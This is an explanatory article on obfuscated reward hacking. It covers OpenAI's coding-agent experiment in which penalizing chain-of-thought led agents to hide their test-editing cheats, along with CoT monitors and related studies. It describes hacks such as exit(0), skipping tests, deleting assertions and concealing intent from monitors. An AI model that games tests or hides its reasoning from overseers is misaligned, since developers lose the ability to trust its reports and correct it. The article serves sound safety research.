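# Obfuscated reward hacking when a model's chain of thought is penalized in training

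## Chains of thought, reward hacking and monitors

Obfuscated reward hacking can arise when developers train a language model to reason in writing and penalize some of that reasoning. The model keeps earning reward by cheating at its tasks, but its written reasoning stops revealing the cheating. Following OpenAI's experiment with coding agents, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Developers worry about it because they use written reasoning to check on their models, and such a penalty can make that check unreliable without anyone noticing.

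### Reinforcement learning and the chain of thought

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a vast body of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes later and needs no text to imitate. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more probable. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a teaching page on one of the simplest procedures of this type, describes the key idea as raising the probability of actions that lead to higher return (total reward) and lowering the probability of those that lead to lower return.

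Suppose a model attempts a programming task eight times and passes twice, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.25. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is 0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two passing attempts, with a weight of 0.75, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other six, with a weight of 0.25. It does this by gradient ascent on the sum of A × log π(token | everything before it) over all the tokens, where π is the model's probability and A is the advantage.

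That expression does not depend on why an attempt scored well. The procedure also learns only from attempts the model produces, and these grow less varied during training because each update favors rewards already found. According to the OpenAI page, a model can get stuck in a local optimum this way. A trick found early may keep the model from finding a proper solution that takes more attempts to discover.

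A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write at length before it acts or answers. That text is its chain of thought, or CoT. OpenAI says in its description of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a 2026 model, that its reasoning models learn through training to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. A coding agent is a model with tools for opening files, editing them and running programs. It alternates between writing chain of thought and taking actions.

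In the simplest version of this training, the grader scores only the result, not the chain of thought. Training still changes the chain of thought, because its tokens are part of attempts that scored well or badly. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare it to activations, the numbers inside the network, because training shapes both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. A chain of thought can therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave.

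Korbak and colleagues also explain why models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, in which information about each token moves upward through a fixed stack of layers. A late layer can pass a result back to an early one only if the model writes the result out as a token and takes it in again on the next pass. A long enough series of steps therefore has to go through the text, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks the model could do without the text but tends to write it anyway. Korbak and colleagues call these two cases necessity and propensity, and they regard propensity as the less robust basis for oversight. Deleting a test file is not a hard task, so it probably falls under propensity.

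None of this forces the text to be English, but pretraining is a reason to expect that it will tend to be readable. Baker and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a search for chains of thought that make a high-reward answer more likely. A model that has learned from human text continues sensible human reasoning with a sensible conclusion, so the most useful chains of thought will probably be in human language and about the task, and training reinforces those. The same holds for plans to cheat, because writing a plan down makes the model more likely to carry it out. After the sentence "This seems hard, let me try to skip some of the unit tests", skipping the tests is a more natural continuation than a genuine fix, or in the paper's notation, p(hack | CoT) > p(genuine fix | CoT).

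This tendency has exceptions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a precursor, R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. The developers corrected this with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning and further reinforcement learning that took language consistency into account. In 2026 OpenAI still found the reasoning of current models generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but cautioned that this may not last.

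### Reward hacking

A reward hack is a way of earning the training reward without doing the task that the designers meant the reward to measure. For example, an agent might receive a small code repository with a function that converts dates incorrectly. Three unit tests, which are short programs that run the function and compare its output with the correct answer, fail as a result. The agent is told to make the tests pass and receives a reward of 1 if they do. It can repair the function, or it can change the expected dates in the test file to match the broken function's output. Changing the test file also earns the reward, but the function still converts dates incorrectly.

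Gui (2026) observes in *Coding or Cheating?* that training reinforces behavior that satisfies the reward but violates its purpose, just as it would reinforce a real solution. Gui lists other known hacks besides editing or deleting tests: writing code that handles the tests' inputs as special cases, and ending the program early with a success signal.

Ordinary users encounter this behavior too. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, cite a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when tests failed. To measure the tendency, they altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set drawn from real software repositories and on 2.9% in a comparable set of short,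 self-contained problems. On another set, rewording the instructions lowered its rate from 92% to 1%. The rates for these 2025 models are a poor guide to current ones. The more lasting result is that how often a model hacks depends heavily on the task and the prompt.

The US standards institute NIST, in late-2025 guidance on cheating in evaluations, takes the view that a hack does not have to break a stated rule. If a model gets its score in a way the evaluator did not intend, the score no longer measures what the evaluator thinks it measures, regardless of what the model understood about the rules. The same reasoning applies to a training reward.

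### What a monitor reads and returns

An edited test file is easy to catch, because a program can restore the original tests and rerun them. Finding subtler hacks requires reading the code, and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) points out that no person can practically review 10,000 or more lines of complex code. Reading the chain of thought is quicker, because models often write out their plan to hack there, sometimes in words as plain as "Let's hack".

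A CoT monitor is a language model that reads another model's chain of thought and flags signs of misbehavior. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, with a page of instructions and no special training. Its prompt contains the task, followed by the agent's thoughts, actions and code changes, presented as the work of a "student". The monitor checks whether the student edited the tests to avoid making the necessary changes, skipped tests or made them pass without the correct functionality, or hardcoded something to pass. It then writes a short report on these criteria and gives a verdict that the student either hacked the tests or did not try to. For some experiments, the researchers removed the actions and left only the chain of thought, to learn how much the reasoning alone reveals.

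OpenAI was using such a monitor on its internal coding agents in March 2026, according to IT Brief UK. The monitor reviewed each session's tool use and reasoning within 30 minutes of the session's end, assigned a category and severity level, and passed suspicious cases to people. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer could also connect a monitor directly to the agent and block flagged actions or replace them with safer ones.

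Recall and precision measure how good a monitor is. Recall is the share of real hacks that the monitor flags, so low recall lets hacks through. Precision is the share of its flags that are real hacks, and when it is low, reviewers waste time on honest runs. For example, suppose 40 of a coding agent's 100 runs contain a hack, and the monitor flags 38 of those 40 along with 12 of the 60 honest runs. Its recall is 38 out of 40, or 95%, and its precision is 38 out of 50, or 76%.

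Calculating both figures requires knowing which 40 runs contain a hack. In practice, researchers often have a reliable test for only one kind of hack, so a monitor that correctly flags another kind appears to have raised a false alarm. Baker and colleagues treat their measured precision as a lower bound for this reason.

### Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

A monitor may miss a hack because the chain of thought doesn't mention it, which is a failure of faithfulness, or because the chain of thought lays out the plan in a form the monitor can't follow, which is a failure of legibility. Legibility therefore depends on who is reading. Faithfulness and legibility both affect monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict some property of the model's behavior from the material it reads.

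In an older, stricter sense, a chain of thought is faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. Baker and colleagues think this definition is too strict. Probably only the full set of activations could represent the entire process, and nobody has an independent record of that process to compare a text with. They instead define faithfulness relative to one property. A chain of thought is faithful with respect to test editing, for example, if it contains all the information relevant to predicting whether the agent will edit the tests, even if it omits much else. In statistical terms, it is a sufficient statistic for that property. They illustrate legibility with a chain of thought in French and a monitor that understands only English, which fails even though the information is there.

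Under these definitions, a monitor's success is more informative than its failure. If a monitor predicts the behavior accurately, the text must be faithful with respect to that behavior and legible to that monitor. If one monitor fails where another succeeds, the text is not legible to the one that failed. If every monitor fails, the text may still contain the information, because a better monitor might have found it.

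Later work mostly separates faithfulness from monitorability, though not always with the same boundaries. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, use the strict sense of faithfulness and describe a case in which a monitor correctly told changed answers from unchanged ones, while seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. So a text can be useful to a monitor before anyone has established how it relates to the underlying computation. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work on the opposite case, in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because their reasoning left out key factors. It also cites a warning that measured faithfulness depends on the classification method, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates that spanned 12.9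 percentage points. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds the condition that reading the chain of thought has to reveal more than the actions alone would.

### What a penalty on the reasoning might do

The obvious next step for a developer with a good monitor is to include its verdict in the reward, so that an attempt earns full reward only if the tests pass and the monitor doesn't flag it. This is one form of CoT pressure, which is any training signal that rewards some chains of thought more than others because of their content.

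The developer penalizes written plans to hack in order to reduce the hacking itself. This may work if writing a plan makes the hack more likely. The penalty may also remove only the written plans and leave the hacking unchanged, or it may prevent some hacks while others continue without a written plan. Another 100 runs of the invented agent from above, with false alarms left out, illustrate these possible results.

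| | Runs with a hack | Hacks flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| After: the behavior stops almost entirely | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| After: only the words stop | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| After: some of each | 20 | 1 | 5% |

A developer who counts flags sees them fall from 38 to 1 in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs a second way to find hacks that does not rely on the chain of thought, such as restoring the original tests and rerunning them. Researchers can build tasks that allow this check, but Baker and colleagues expect that developers may not have one for more complex and varied tasks.

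### Evaluation awareness

Developers might also want to remove statements of evaluation awareness from chains of thought. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and is not in deployment, meaning real use. The awareness is verbalized when the model states this in its chain of thought, as in "This appears to be a test", and unverbalized when the model recognizes the test without saying so. Developers run safety tests to predict what a model will do in deployment, and Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, note that a test is only meaningful if the model behaves the same way in both settings. If a model refuses harmful requests more often when it recognizes a test, its score overstates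 how safe it will be in use. Studies disagree about the size of this effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts a study that found little causal effect of verbalized awareness in open-weight reasoning models with another in which it raised one model's refusal rate. Donnelly and colleagues also point out that when fewer chains of thought mention a test, the model may be recognizing tests less often, or it may be recognizing them and no longer saying so.

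## OpenAI's experiment with coding agents

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues released a paper reporting two studies that differed in the agent, the tasks and what the monitor could read. In the monitoring study, they measured how many of a frontier reasoning model's reward hacks a monitor caught during a training run. In the penalty experiment, they trained a less capable agent on tasks with an easy hack built in and made its reward depend on the monitor's verdict. Obfuscated reward hacking appeared only in the penalty experiment.

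### Reward hacks in a frontier training run

The frontier model was in the same class as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which were among the most capable reasoning models at the time. OpenAI gave it partly finished code repositories and told it to make all the unit tests pass. During training, it found two hacks that worked in nearly all of these environments.

Baker and colleagues call one of the hacks exit(0). A program returns a number when it ends, and by convention 0 means that nothing went wrong. The agent found that it could end the program with a 0 before all the tests had run, and the environment counted this as a pass. The other hack, raise SkipTest, uses an exception from Python's testing tools. Programmers raise it when a test does not apply, such as a Windows test on a Linux machine, and the tools record the test as skipped and move on. The agent raised it to skip tests it was supposed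 to pass.

OpenAI's chart of the run has a large spike for each hack. Each spike collapses after staff noticed the hack and fixed the bug behind it. (Fixing bugs that a monitor helped to find may itself put slight pressure on the chain of thought, one of several indirect pressures that the paper lists.)

The agent also found hacks that worked only in particular tasks. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a task in which the agent noticed that the tests checked only for successful completion, so it inserted "return true" instead of writing the requested function. In another task, it built an empty imitation of Pandas, a data analysis library, and replaced 19 project files with similar stand-ins until the tests passed. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger thezvi, describes two more hacks. The agent decompiled files that happened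 to contain the solution, and it wrote code that searched the repository for the test file at run time and extracted the value the test expected. A developer can write a program to detect a known hack such as exit(0), but a monitor that reads for intent can also flag hacks nobody has listed.

Baker and colleagues compared two versions of their GPT-4o monitor to measure how much the chain of thought helped. One read the agent's chain of thought and actions, and the other read only the actions. Across the two widespread hacks, the monitor with the chain of thought caught 95% of hacked runs, and the action-only monitor caught 60%. The gap was much larger for one hack (93% against 40%) than for the other (97% against 80%). According to OpenAI's chart, the action-only monitor caught very few hacks that the other missed.

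thezvi wondered why the action monitor did not do better with hacks this plain. One possible reason is that programs exit early and skip tests for legitimate purposes too, so a reader of the code has to work out the purpose, while the agent's thoughts often state it. OpenAI expects the gap to widen as agents' actions become more complex.

GPT-4o was also a weaker model than the agent it monitored. This matters because developers may have to monitor their most capable model with a less capable one.

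OpenAI researchers returned to the comparison later in 2025 with a larger set of evaluations, described in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They score a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaving runs it flags by the share of runs without misbehavior that it doesn't flag, so random guessing earns 0.25. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did significantly better than monitors that read only the actions and final answers. This is a harder test of the reasoning than the earlier comparison, in which the better monitor also saw the actions. OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, describes most frontier reasoning models as "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so".

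Baker and colleagues also used a monitor to look for self-awareness, meaning signs in the chain of thought that the agent was reasoning about its own training. According to a passage of their paper quoted by a reader in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, the monitor raised only a few hundred flags over the whole run, most of them false alarms. Phrases such as "As chatgpt, I need to..." had set off an early version. In a few real cases, the agent suggested that a task might be oddly structured because it was "in training".

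### Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward

Baker and colleagues tested a penalty based on the monitor's verdict in a setting where they could independently verify what the agent had done.

The agent, which was not a frontier model, was again given coding tasks with unit tests. It was told not to edit the tests, but it could, and it received the reward if the edited tests passed. thezvi calls this a honeypot, a trap with an attractive hack that is very easy to detect afterwards. A program could therefore use a fixed rule to decide whether each run counted as cheating, without relying on the monitor or the chain of thought.

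The researchers trained the agent in two ways. The baseline agent received a reward whenever the tests passed. The other agent trained under CoT pressure, with this reward:

R = 1 if the tests pass and the monitor does not flag the chain of thought; otherwise R = 0.

This monitor read only the chain of thought, not the agent's edits or final code, because the researchers wanted to study supervision of the reasoning in isolation.

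The baseline agent, trained with an ordinary reward on a hackable task, learned to cheat and cheated more as training went on. It still wrote its plans in its chain of thought after many training steps, so the monitor caught almost all of the cheating.

The agent under CoT pressure produced more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of this remaining cheating. This is closest to the mixed result in the invented example above, in which some hacks stop and the rest continue without a written plan. According to thezvi, the share of genuine solutions eventually fell for both agents, since cheating was still the better way to earn the reward.

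Baker and colleagues write that without a true measure of cheating, "we would not be able to tell this agent is misaligned". The next section covers why penalizing reasoning can produce this outcome.

In a later paper, *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) also examined how little a low monitor reading can prove. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on short Python problems that it could hack by hardcoding the answer to a visible test. Their monitors measured whether the model had settled on its final answer early, rather than looking for suspicious statements in its chain of thought. They did this by cutting the chain of thought short and having the model answer from that point. The training penalized settling early because a hardcoded answer is available from the start.

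At the end of training, the median score was zero in all six runs with this penalty, but the share of attempts that were hacks ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. Three of the six runs differed only in random seed, and their shares still ranged from 15.6% to 93.8%. In the runs with heavy hacking, the model filled the opening of its reasoning with generic planning and introduced the hardcoded answer after the cut.

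Zhou and Tao's monitors work too differently from OpenAI's for their experiment to count as a replication, but the variation between their seeds is a reason for caution about OpenAI's result. If chance alone can change the hacking rate that much in one setup, the exact amount of cheating that remained in OpenAI's experiment should not be assumed to hold for other models. The monitor's near-zero recall on that cheating is more informative than the amount.

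### A benign chain of thought and a rewritten test

OpenAI published an excerpt from each agent. The baseline agent was working on a repository with an unimplemented build tool. In its chain of thought, it explains that a function in the test configuration file can skip every test, gives the code, and concludes, "This should skip all tests." The edit that follows contains the same code, so the hack is easy for a monitor to flag.

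The agent trained under CoT pressure had a different task, in which a test expected a counter called "succession" to be 0 after the start of a new build. Its chain of thought begins with "Nothing problematic here" and then reads like ordinary debugging. The agent considered where the counter might go up too early, checked whether one property only reads a value, and reached the plausible diagnosis that a function increments the counter when it should not. But instead of changing that function, the agent opened the test and deleted the line that compared the counter with 0. It replaced the line with a comment that the value "may be 0 or 1", the words "Adjusting expectation", and the Python statement "pass", which does nothing, so the test could no longer fail because of the counter's value.

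The plan to cheat appears briefly in the reasoning, whose last line proposes a fix to the function, "or test adapted to behavior". In the LessWrong discussion, one reader first suspected steganography, a hidden code that would carry the real reasoning inside harmless text, but withdrew most of that suspicion after rereading the excerpt. The diagnosis now looked to the reader like a real attempt to find a bug, and the decision to change the test appeared only in those few words at the end. The reader thought that a clearer statement, such as a plan to adapt the test to match the code's current behavior, would probably have set off the monitor.

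It isn't obvious whether this is a failure of faithfulness or of legibility, as the previous section uses those terms. If the closing words are a real trace of the decision, the chain of thought was still partly faithful about test editing, and a more careful monitor might have caught it. If the agent would have edited the test without them, a monitor can learn little from them. Another participant in the discussion took roughly the second view, arguing that the hack is so straightforward that the model could carry it out without any reasoning, which would make the text mostly irrelevant to the hack. One excerpt isn't enough to settle the question. A better test would be to remove or change the reasoning and then count the hacks, and the same participant proposed experiments like this.

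The excerpt also shows what OpenAI means by "hidden intent", which describes how the text affects a reader. The experiment measured flags and edits, not whether the model represented the monitor or had anything like a purpose of deceiving it. The result could have occurred without either, because the reward made some combinations of text and action more probable, and the combination in the excerpt earned the full reward.

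A monitor that could see the edit would have had little trouble detecting the reward hack. The agent removed an assertion from a test file it had been told not to change and left a comment about adjusting the expectation.

### Filtering attempts instead of penalizing them

A developer can use the same monitor for rejection sampling instead of putting it into the reward. The agent trains on the task reward alone. After training, the monitor checks the chain of thought from each attempt at a task, and the developer discards any flagged attempt and samples another. Baker and colleagues allowed up to 32 samples per task. Because the monitor's verdicts aren't used in training, they can't train the model to write differently.

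The results depended on how long the agents had trained. With little reinforcement learning, adding the monitor to the reward was a strict improvement, in the paper's words as quoted by thezvi, because the agent became more capable without hacking more than the baseline. With more training, the agent began to produce harmless-looking chains of thought followed by hacks it had not explicitly reasoned about.

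Rejection sampling did not solve the problem late in training either. The baseline agent cheated more and more as training continued, which left fewer and fewer good attempts to select. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor flags each attempt at a task with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it flags all 32 attempts is p to the power of 32. If p is 0.9, this is about 3%, so the developer nearly always finds an attempt that passes the monitor. If p is 0.99, it is about 72%, so most tasks yield no usable attempt. Even an attempt that passes may be an honest failure to solve the task.

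Rejection sampling, however, leaves the developer better informed when it fails. If it runs out of acceptable attempts, the developer has 32 flagged transcripts and knows that the agent is cheating. When the penalty fails, the agent cheats without being flagged. Someone who cares only about the share of tasks solved properly might still choose the penalty, since the penalized agent solved more of them. The argument against the penalty depends on how valuable it is to know how often the agent cheats.

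The early improvement also makes the problem harder to manage. A developer who tries a light penalty may see a better agent and fewer flags, and both improvements can be real. If the developer keeps training, the number of flags stays low but no longer shows that the agent is behaving well. OpenAI acknowledges that light pressure can produce more capable and better-behaved models, but warns that it is hard to measure when a model begins to hide its intent.

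### What the limits of the experiment weaken

OpenAI advises against putting strong training pressure on chains of thought, partly because of this experiment. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), also from OpenAI, cites the same finding as a reason for the company's policy against grading chains of thought. It therefore matters how much of the result comes from the particular setup.

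The most important limitation is that the monitor used for the penalty read only the model's reasoning. OpenAI says this kind of hacking was possible only for that reason. In the frontier run and in most practical uses, the monitor also reads the model's actions, and a monitor that could see test edits would probably have caught nearly all of them. The near-zero recall is therefore not an estimate of how much a monitor with the full transcript would miss in production.

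But the restriction does not make the chain of thought reliable evidence. If training removes what the reasoning reveals, a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the actions can detect hacks only from the actions. In the frontier run, monitoring actions alone gave a recall of 60%, and only 40% for one of the hacks. Recall might be even lower for a penalized agent, because penalizing the hacks a monitor detects would also favor hacks that are hard to recognize from the actions. Baker and colleagues did not test this. People who disagree about how serious the result is mostly disagree about this case, in which the monitor sees the actions but cannot easily judge them.

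The hack was also simple enough for the agent to carry out without writing the plan in its chain of thought. The result does not show that a penalty would hide plans for hacks so complex that the agent has to work them out in writing. The hack was easy to find as well, so the agent had many chances to produce a version that the monitor missed. If an agent rarely attempts a hack and the monitor catches those attempts, training may eliminate the hack before the agent produces an unflagged version.

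The agent was not a frontier model, and the experiment doesn't show how the results would change with capability, because it compares two ways of training one kind of agent. A stronger agent might find subtler hacks and need less written reasoning for the simple ones. It might also solve the tasks properly so early in training that it never has much reason to explore the hacks.

Baker and colleagues' measure of cheating was a lower bound, because they used a fixed rule that misses hacks they did not foresee. The main finding still holds, since the hacks the rule counted were real and the monitor missed almost all of them. The size of the fall in cheating is less certain. If the penalty moved the agent from test editing toward some hack outside the rule, cheating fell by less than measured, and some of the additional solutions counted as genuine were hacks.

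Two choices in the design of the penalty may also have affected the result. Under the changed reward, an agent that cheated and got caught received 0, and so did an agent that tried honestly and failed. On a task it could hardly ever solve, the agent was therefore no worse off cheating, even if the monitor caught it nine times in ten. A large negative reward for flagged attempts would change this, and an agent trained that way might stop cheating before it learned to cheat without being flagged. It might also have a stronger reason to avoid flags by any means, so the result is hard to predict. The second choice was to keep the monitor fixed while the agent changed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, included this condition in a comment quoted by thezvi, saying that training against a "static monitor" will likely produce an obfuscated reward hacker.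 The experiment provides little evidence about a monitor that developers keep correcting with the help of an independent check.

Finally, all the tasks came from one family of environments, agentic coding with unit tests. Later work has weakened this objection. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) built one coding environment modeled on OpenAI's and others quite different from it. In one of these others, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to solve difficult mathematics problems, and the grader accepted any negative number as correct. The model also received a reward from a monitor that checked its chain of thought for signs of hacking. It learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the grader. In a task that used Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs,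 the hacking rate was 97.58% after training with a monitor's reward, and the monitor's accuracy was 1.88%. These experiments again used small models and hacks that the researchers planted, so they extend the result to other subjects more than to realistic conditions.

The baseline may be the least generalizable part of OpenAI's experiment. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open-weight models on flawed rewards without penalizing their reasoning. One reward favored answers that exceeded the word limit in the instructions. The models learned to hack in most attempts, but a monitor reading their chains of thought flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. On the word-limit task, answers could reach three times the limit while the reasoning was mainly about staying within it.

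The tasks probably account for some of the difference. OpenAI's agent had to open a test file and change it, a step that a coding agent tends to mention, whereas a model's answers can get longer without the model planning it. The comparison within OpenAI's experiment is still valid because both agents faced the same tasks, and only the one under CoT pressure stopped revealing its hacks. But Yan and Hewitt's models weren't trained under CoT pressure, so a developer who leaves the chain of thought ungraded can't count on the near-complete recall that OpenAI had with its baseline.

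## Why a penalty on the reasoning can leave the hacking in place

The agent that OpenAI trained against a monitor cheated less than the baseline agent and hid nearly all of its remaining cheating. A small calculation shows how both effects can result from which attempts are rewarded.

### What the reward pays for

OpenAI's reward R was 1 only if the tests passed and the monitor stayed silent. If the monitor is equally likely to flag passing and failing attempts, a strategy's expected reward is

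E[R] = P(tests pass) × (1 − P(monitor flags)).

An agent has roughly three strategies on a task it can hack. It can try to solve the problem, hack the tests and state the plan in its chain of thought (an open hack), or hack them the same way after ordinary-looking reasoning (a silent hack). All the numbers in the following example are invented.

| Strategy | Tests pass | Monitor flags | Expected reward |
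|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine work | 20% | 5% | 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 |
| Open hack | 95% | 95% | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 |
| Silent hack | 90% | 2% | 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 |

Genuine work usually fails because the tasks are hard, and the monitor sometimes flags it by mistake. When the agent hacks without mentioning it in its reasoning, the hack passes a little less often than one it writes out, because the agent has no written plan to follow.

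Without the penalty, an open hack earns an average reward of 0.95 and genuine work earns 0.20. With it, genuine work earns four times as much as an open hack. But a silent hack earns more than four times as much as genuine work, because the penalty depends on whether the monitor flagged the text, not on whether the agent hacked.

### How the mix of strategies changes

Suppose the agent starts with 50% genuine work, 49% open hacks and 1% silent hacks. In 1,000 attempts, about 127 earn the reward, of which 95 are genuine, 23 are open hacks and 9 are silent hacks. In a simple model of training, the next round has the same mix of strategies as those 127, which is about 75%, 18% and 7%. This is equivalent to multiplying each starting share by its expected reward, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

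Brun and Sun (2026) study this rule in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* and trace it through several current methods. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) derive the same rule for an established reinforcement learning method that refits the agent to its own past attempts, weighted by reward. Applying the rule for three rounds gives the following results.

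| Round | Genuine work | Open hacks | Silent hacks | All hacking | Recall | All runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 49% | 1% | 50% | 93% | 49% |
| 1 | 75% | 18% | 7% | 25% | 69% | 21% |
| 2 | 67% | 4% | 29% | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.5% | 66% | 67% | 3% | 3% |

In the first round, hacking falls by half and the share of tasks the agent solves properly rises from 10% to 15%, because open hacks become less common relative to genuine work while silent hacks are still rare. By the second round, few open hacks are left to remove and silent hacks have become more common, so hacking starts to rise again. By the third round, two thirds of the runs are hacks, and the agent properly solves only about 7% of its tasks.

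A developer without an independent check would not see this decline. The share of flagged runs falls in every round, and the average reward rises from 0.13 at the start to 0.65 after the third round. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the average reward can never fall under this rule.

The same model reproduces OpenAI's baseline. When the reward depends only on the tests, hacking reaches 99% after three rounds, nearly all of it is open, and the monitor's recall stays at 93%. The penalized agent hacks less than the baseline in every round shown, as OpenAI found, even as its own hacking increases.

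When Brun and Sun describe the rule, one of the methods they list is rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which a developer samples outputs, discards the poor ones and trains the model on the rest. OpenAI's filter ran after training had finished, so it couldn't change the agent. But a developer who uses a monitor to remove suspicious transcripts from a training set is applying CoT pressure, with the update shown in the table, even if they think of it as cleaning data.

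### The assumptions that drive the result

The example works only if the agent sometimes hacks silently before the penalty takes effect. If the starting share of silent hacks is zero, it stays zero, because zero times a high reward is still zero. Brun and Sun's convergence result has the same restriction, since the rule finds the best strategy only among those the agent already uses. If the agent's only options were genuine work and open hacks, the penalty would work as intended, and hacking would fall to 20%, then 6%, then 1.5%.

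Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so silent hacks are usually possible from the start, even if they are rare. Brun and Sun's bound on the number of rounds grows only logarithmically as their starting share shrinks, so making silent hacks much rarer delays them only a little. In the example, they overtake genuine work in the third round if they start at 1 in 100, and in the sixth if they start at 1 in 10,000.

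That calculation uses expected values, but each training update depends on a finite sample of attempts. If the developer draws 2,000 attempts per round and silent hacks make up 1 in 10,000, a given round has about an 82% chance of containing none for the update to reinforce. Luck in this early period is one reason identical setups could end up with very different amounts of hacking.

For hacking to survive the penalty, silent hacks must also pass the tests often enough. In the example they pass 90% of the time, but they would earn more reward than genuine work at any pass rate above about 19%. If a hack passed less often than that without a written plan, the penalty would remove it along with the open hacks.

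The difficulty of genuine work matters just as much. Genuine work would have to pass about 93% of the time, instead of 20%, to earn more reward than a silent hack. Improving the agent's ability to do the task therefore helps, but on tasks with an easy hack, the agent has to become very good before genuine work earns more reward.

Finally, the monitor has to miss silent hacks. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought sees little evidence of them, which is why the example uses a 2% flag rate. If the monitor could also read the agent's actions, it might flag 60% of silent hacks, matching the recall of OpenAI's action-only monitor in its frontier run. A silent hack would then earn 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36, still almost twice the reward for genuine work. Silent hacks would overtake genuine work in the seventh round instead of the third. The monitor would have to flag about 79% of them to make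 genuine work the better strategy.

Making the penalty larger doesn't solve this. Suppose the agent gets 1 for passing the tests and loses c whenever the monitor flags it. Genuine work then earns 0.20 − 0.05c on average, and a silent hack earns 0.90 − 0.02c. The silent hack earns more for every value of c, and the gap widens as c grows because the monitor flags genuine work more often. A larger penalty can make open hacks disappear faster, but it deters silent hacks only if the monitor flags them more often than genuine work.

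Real training does not follow the multiplication rule exactly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyzes ordinary gradient ascent on a mix of strategies. Gradient ascent closely resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. But under gradient ascent, the number that determines a strategy's probability changes at a rate equal to that difference multiplied by the strategy's current share, which slows down rare strategies. At the start of the example, the number for genuine work would rise about four times as fast as the number for silent hacks. The early improvement would last longer than in the table and concealment would come later, so a short training run could look like a complete success.

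A bigger simplification is that the example treats the three strategies as separate and fixed. In a real model they share parameters, so training one can affect the others, and a model that learns to write harmless-looking reasoning on one task may do the same on others. The example shows that the reward is enough to produce early improvement followed by concealment, but it can't be used to predict how much of either will occur in a particular training run.

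### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

Several groups have trained models with a reward on the chain of thought, and the reasoning became obfuscated in some cases and stayed readable in others. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to predict which will happen.

The framework divides the reward into two parts. The output reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the tests pass. The CoT reward depends only on the text of the chain of thought, such as whether a monitor flags it. The CoT reward acts on what the model writes, while the output reward acts on the computation the model carries out while writing, since that computation has to produce a good result. Normally the text describes the computation reasonably well. The framework starts from this assumption, because current models have a strong tendency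 to reason transparently, and then considers what could make the text stop describing the computation accurately.

A reward on the chain of thought (CoT) conflicts with a reward on the output if text that earns a high CoT reward cannot describe the computation that earns a high output reward. Obfuscated reward hacking is an example. The output reward favors computing a hack and the CoT reward favors text that doesn't mention one, so a model can earn both only by leaving the hack out of its CoT.

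Rewards are orthogonal if some text can earn the CoT reward and still describe the model's computation accurately. The paper's example is a reward for writing entirely in capital letters. The chain of thought can still describe a plan to hack the tests in capitals, so the reward doesn't make the plan harder for a monitor to detect.

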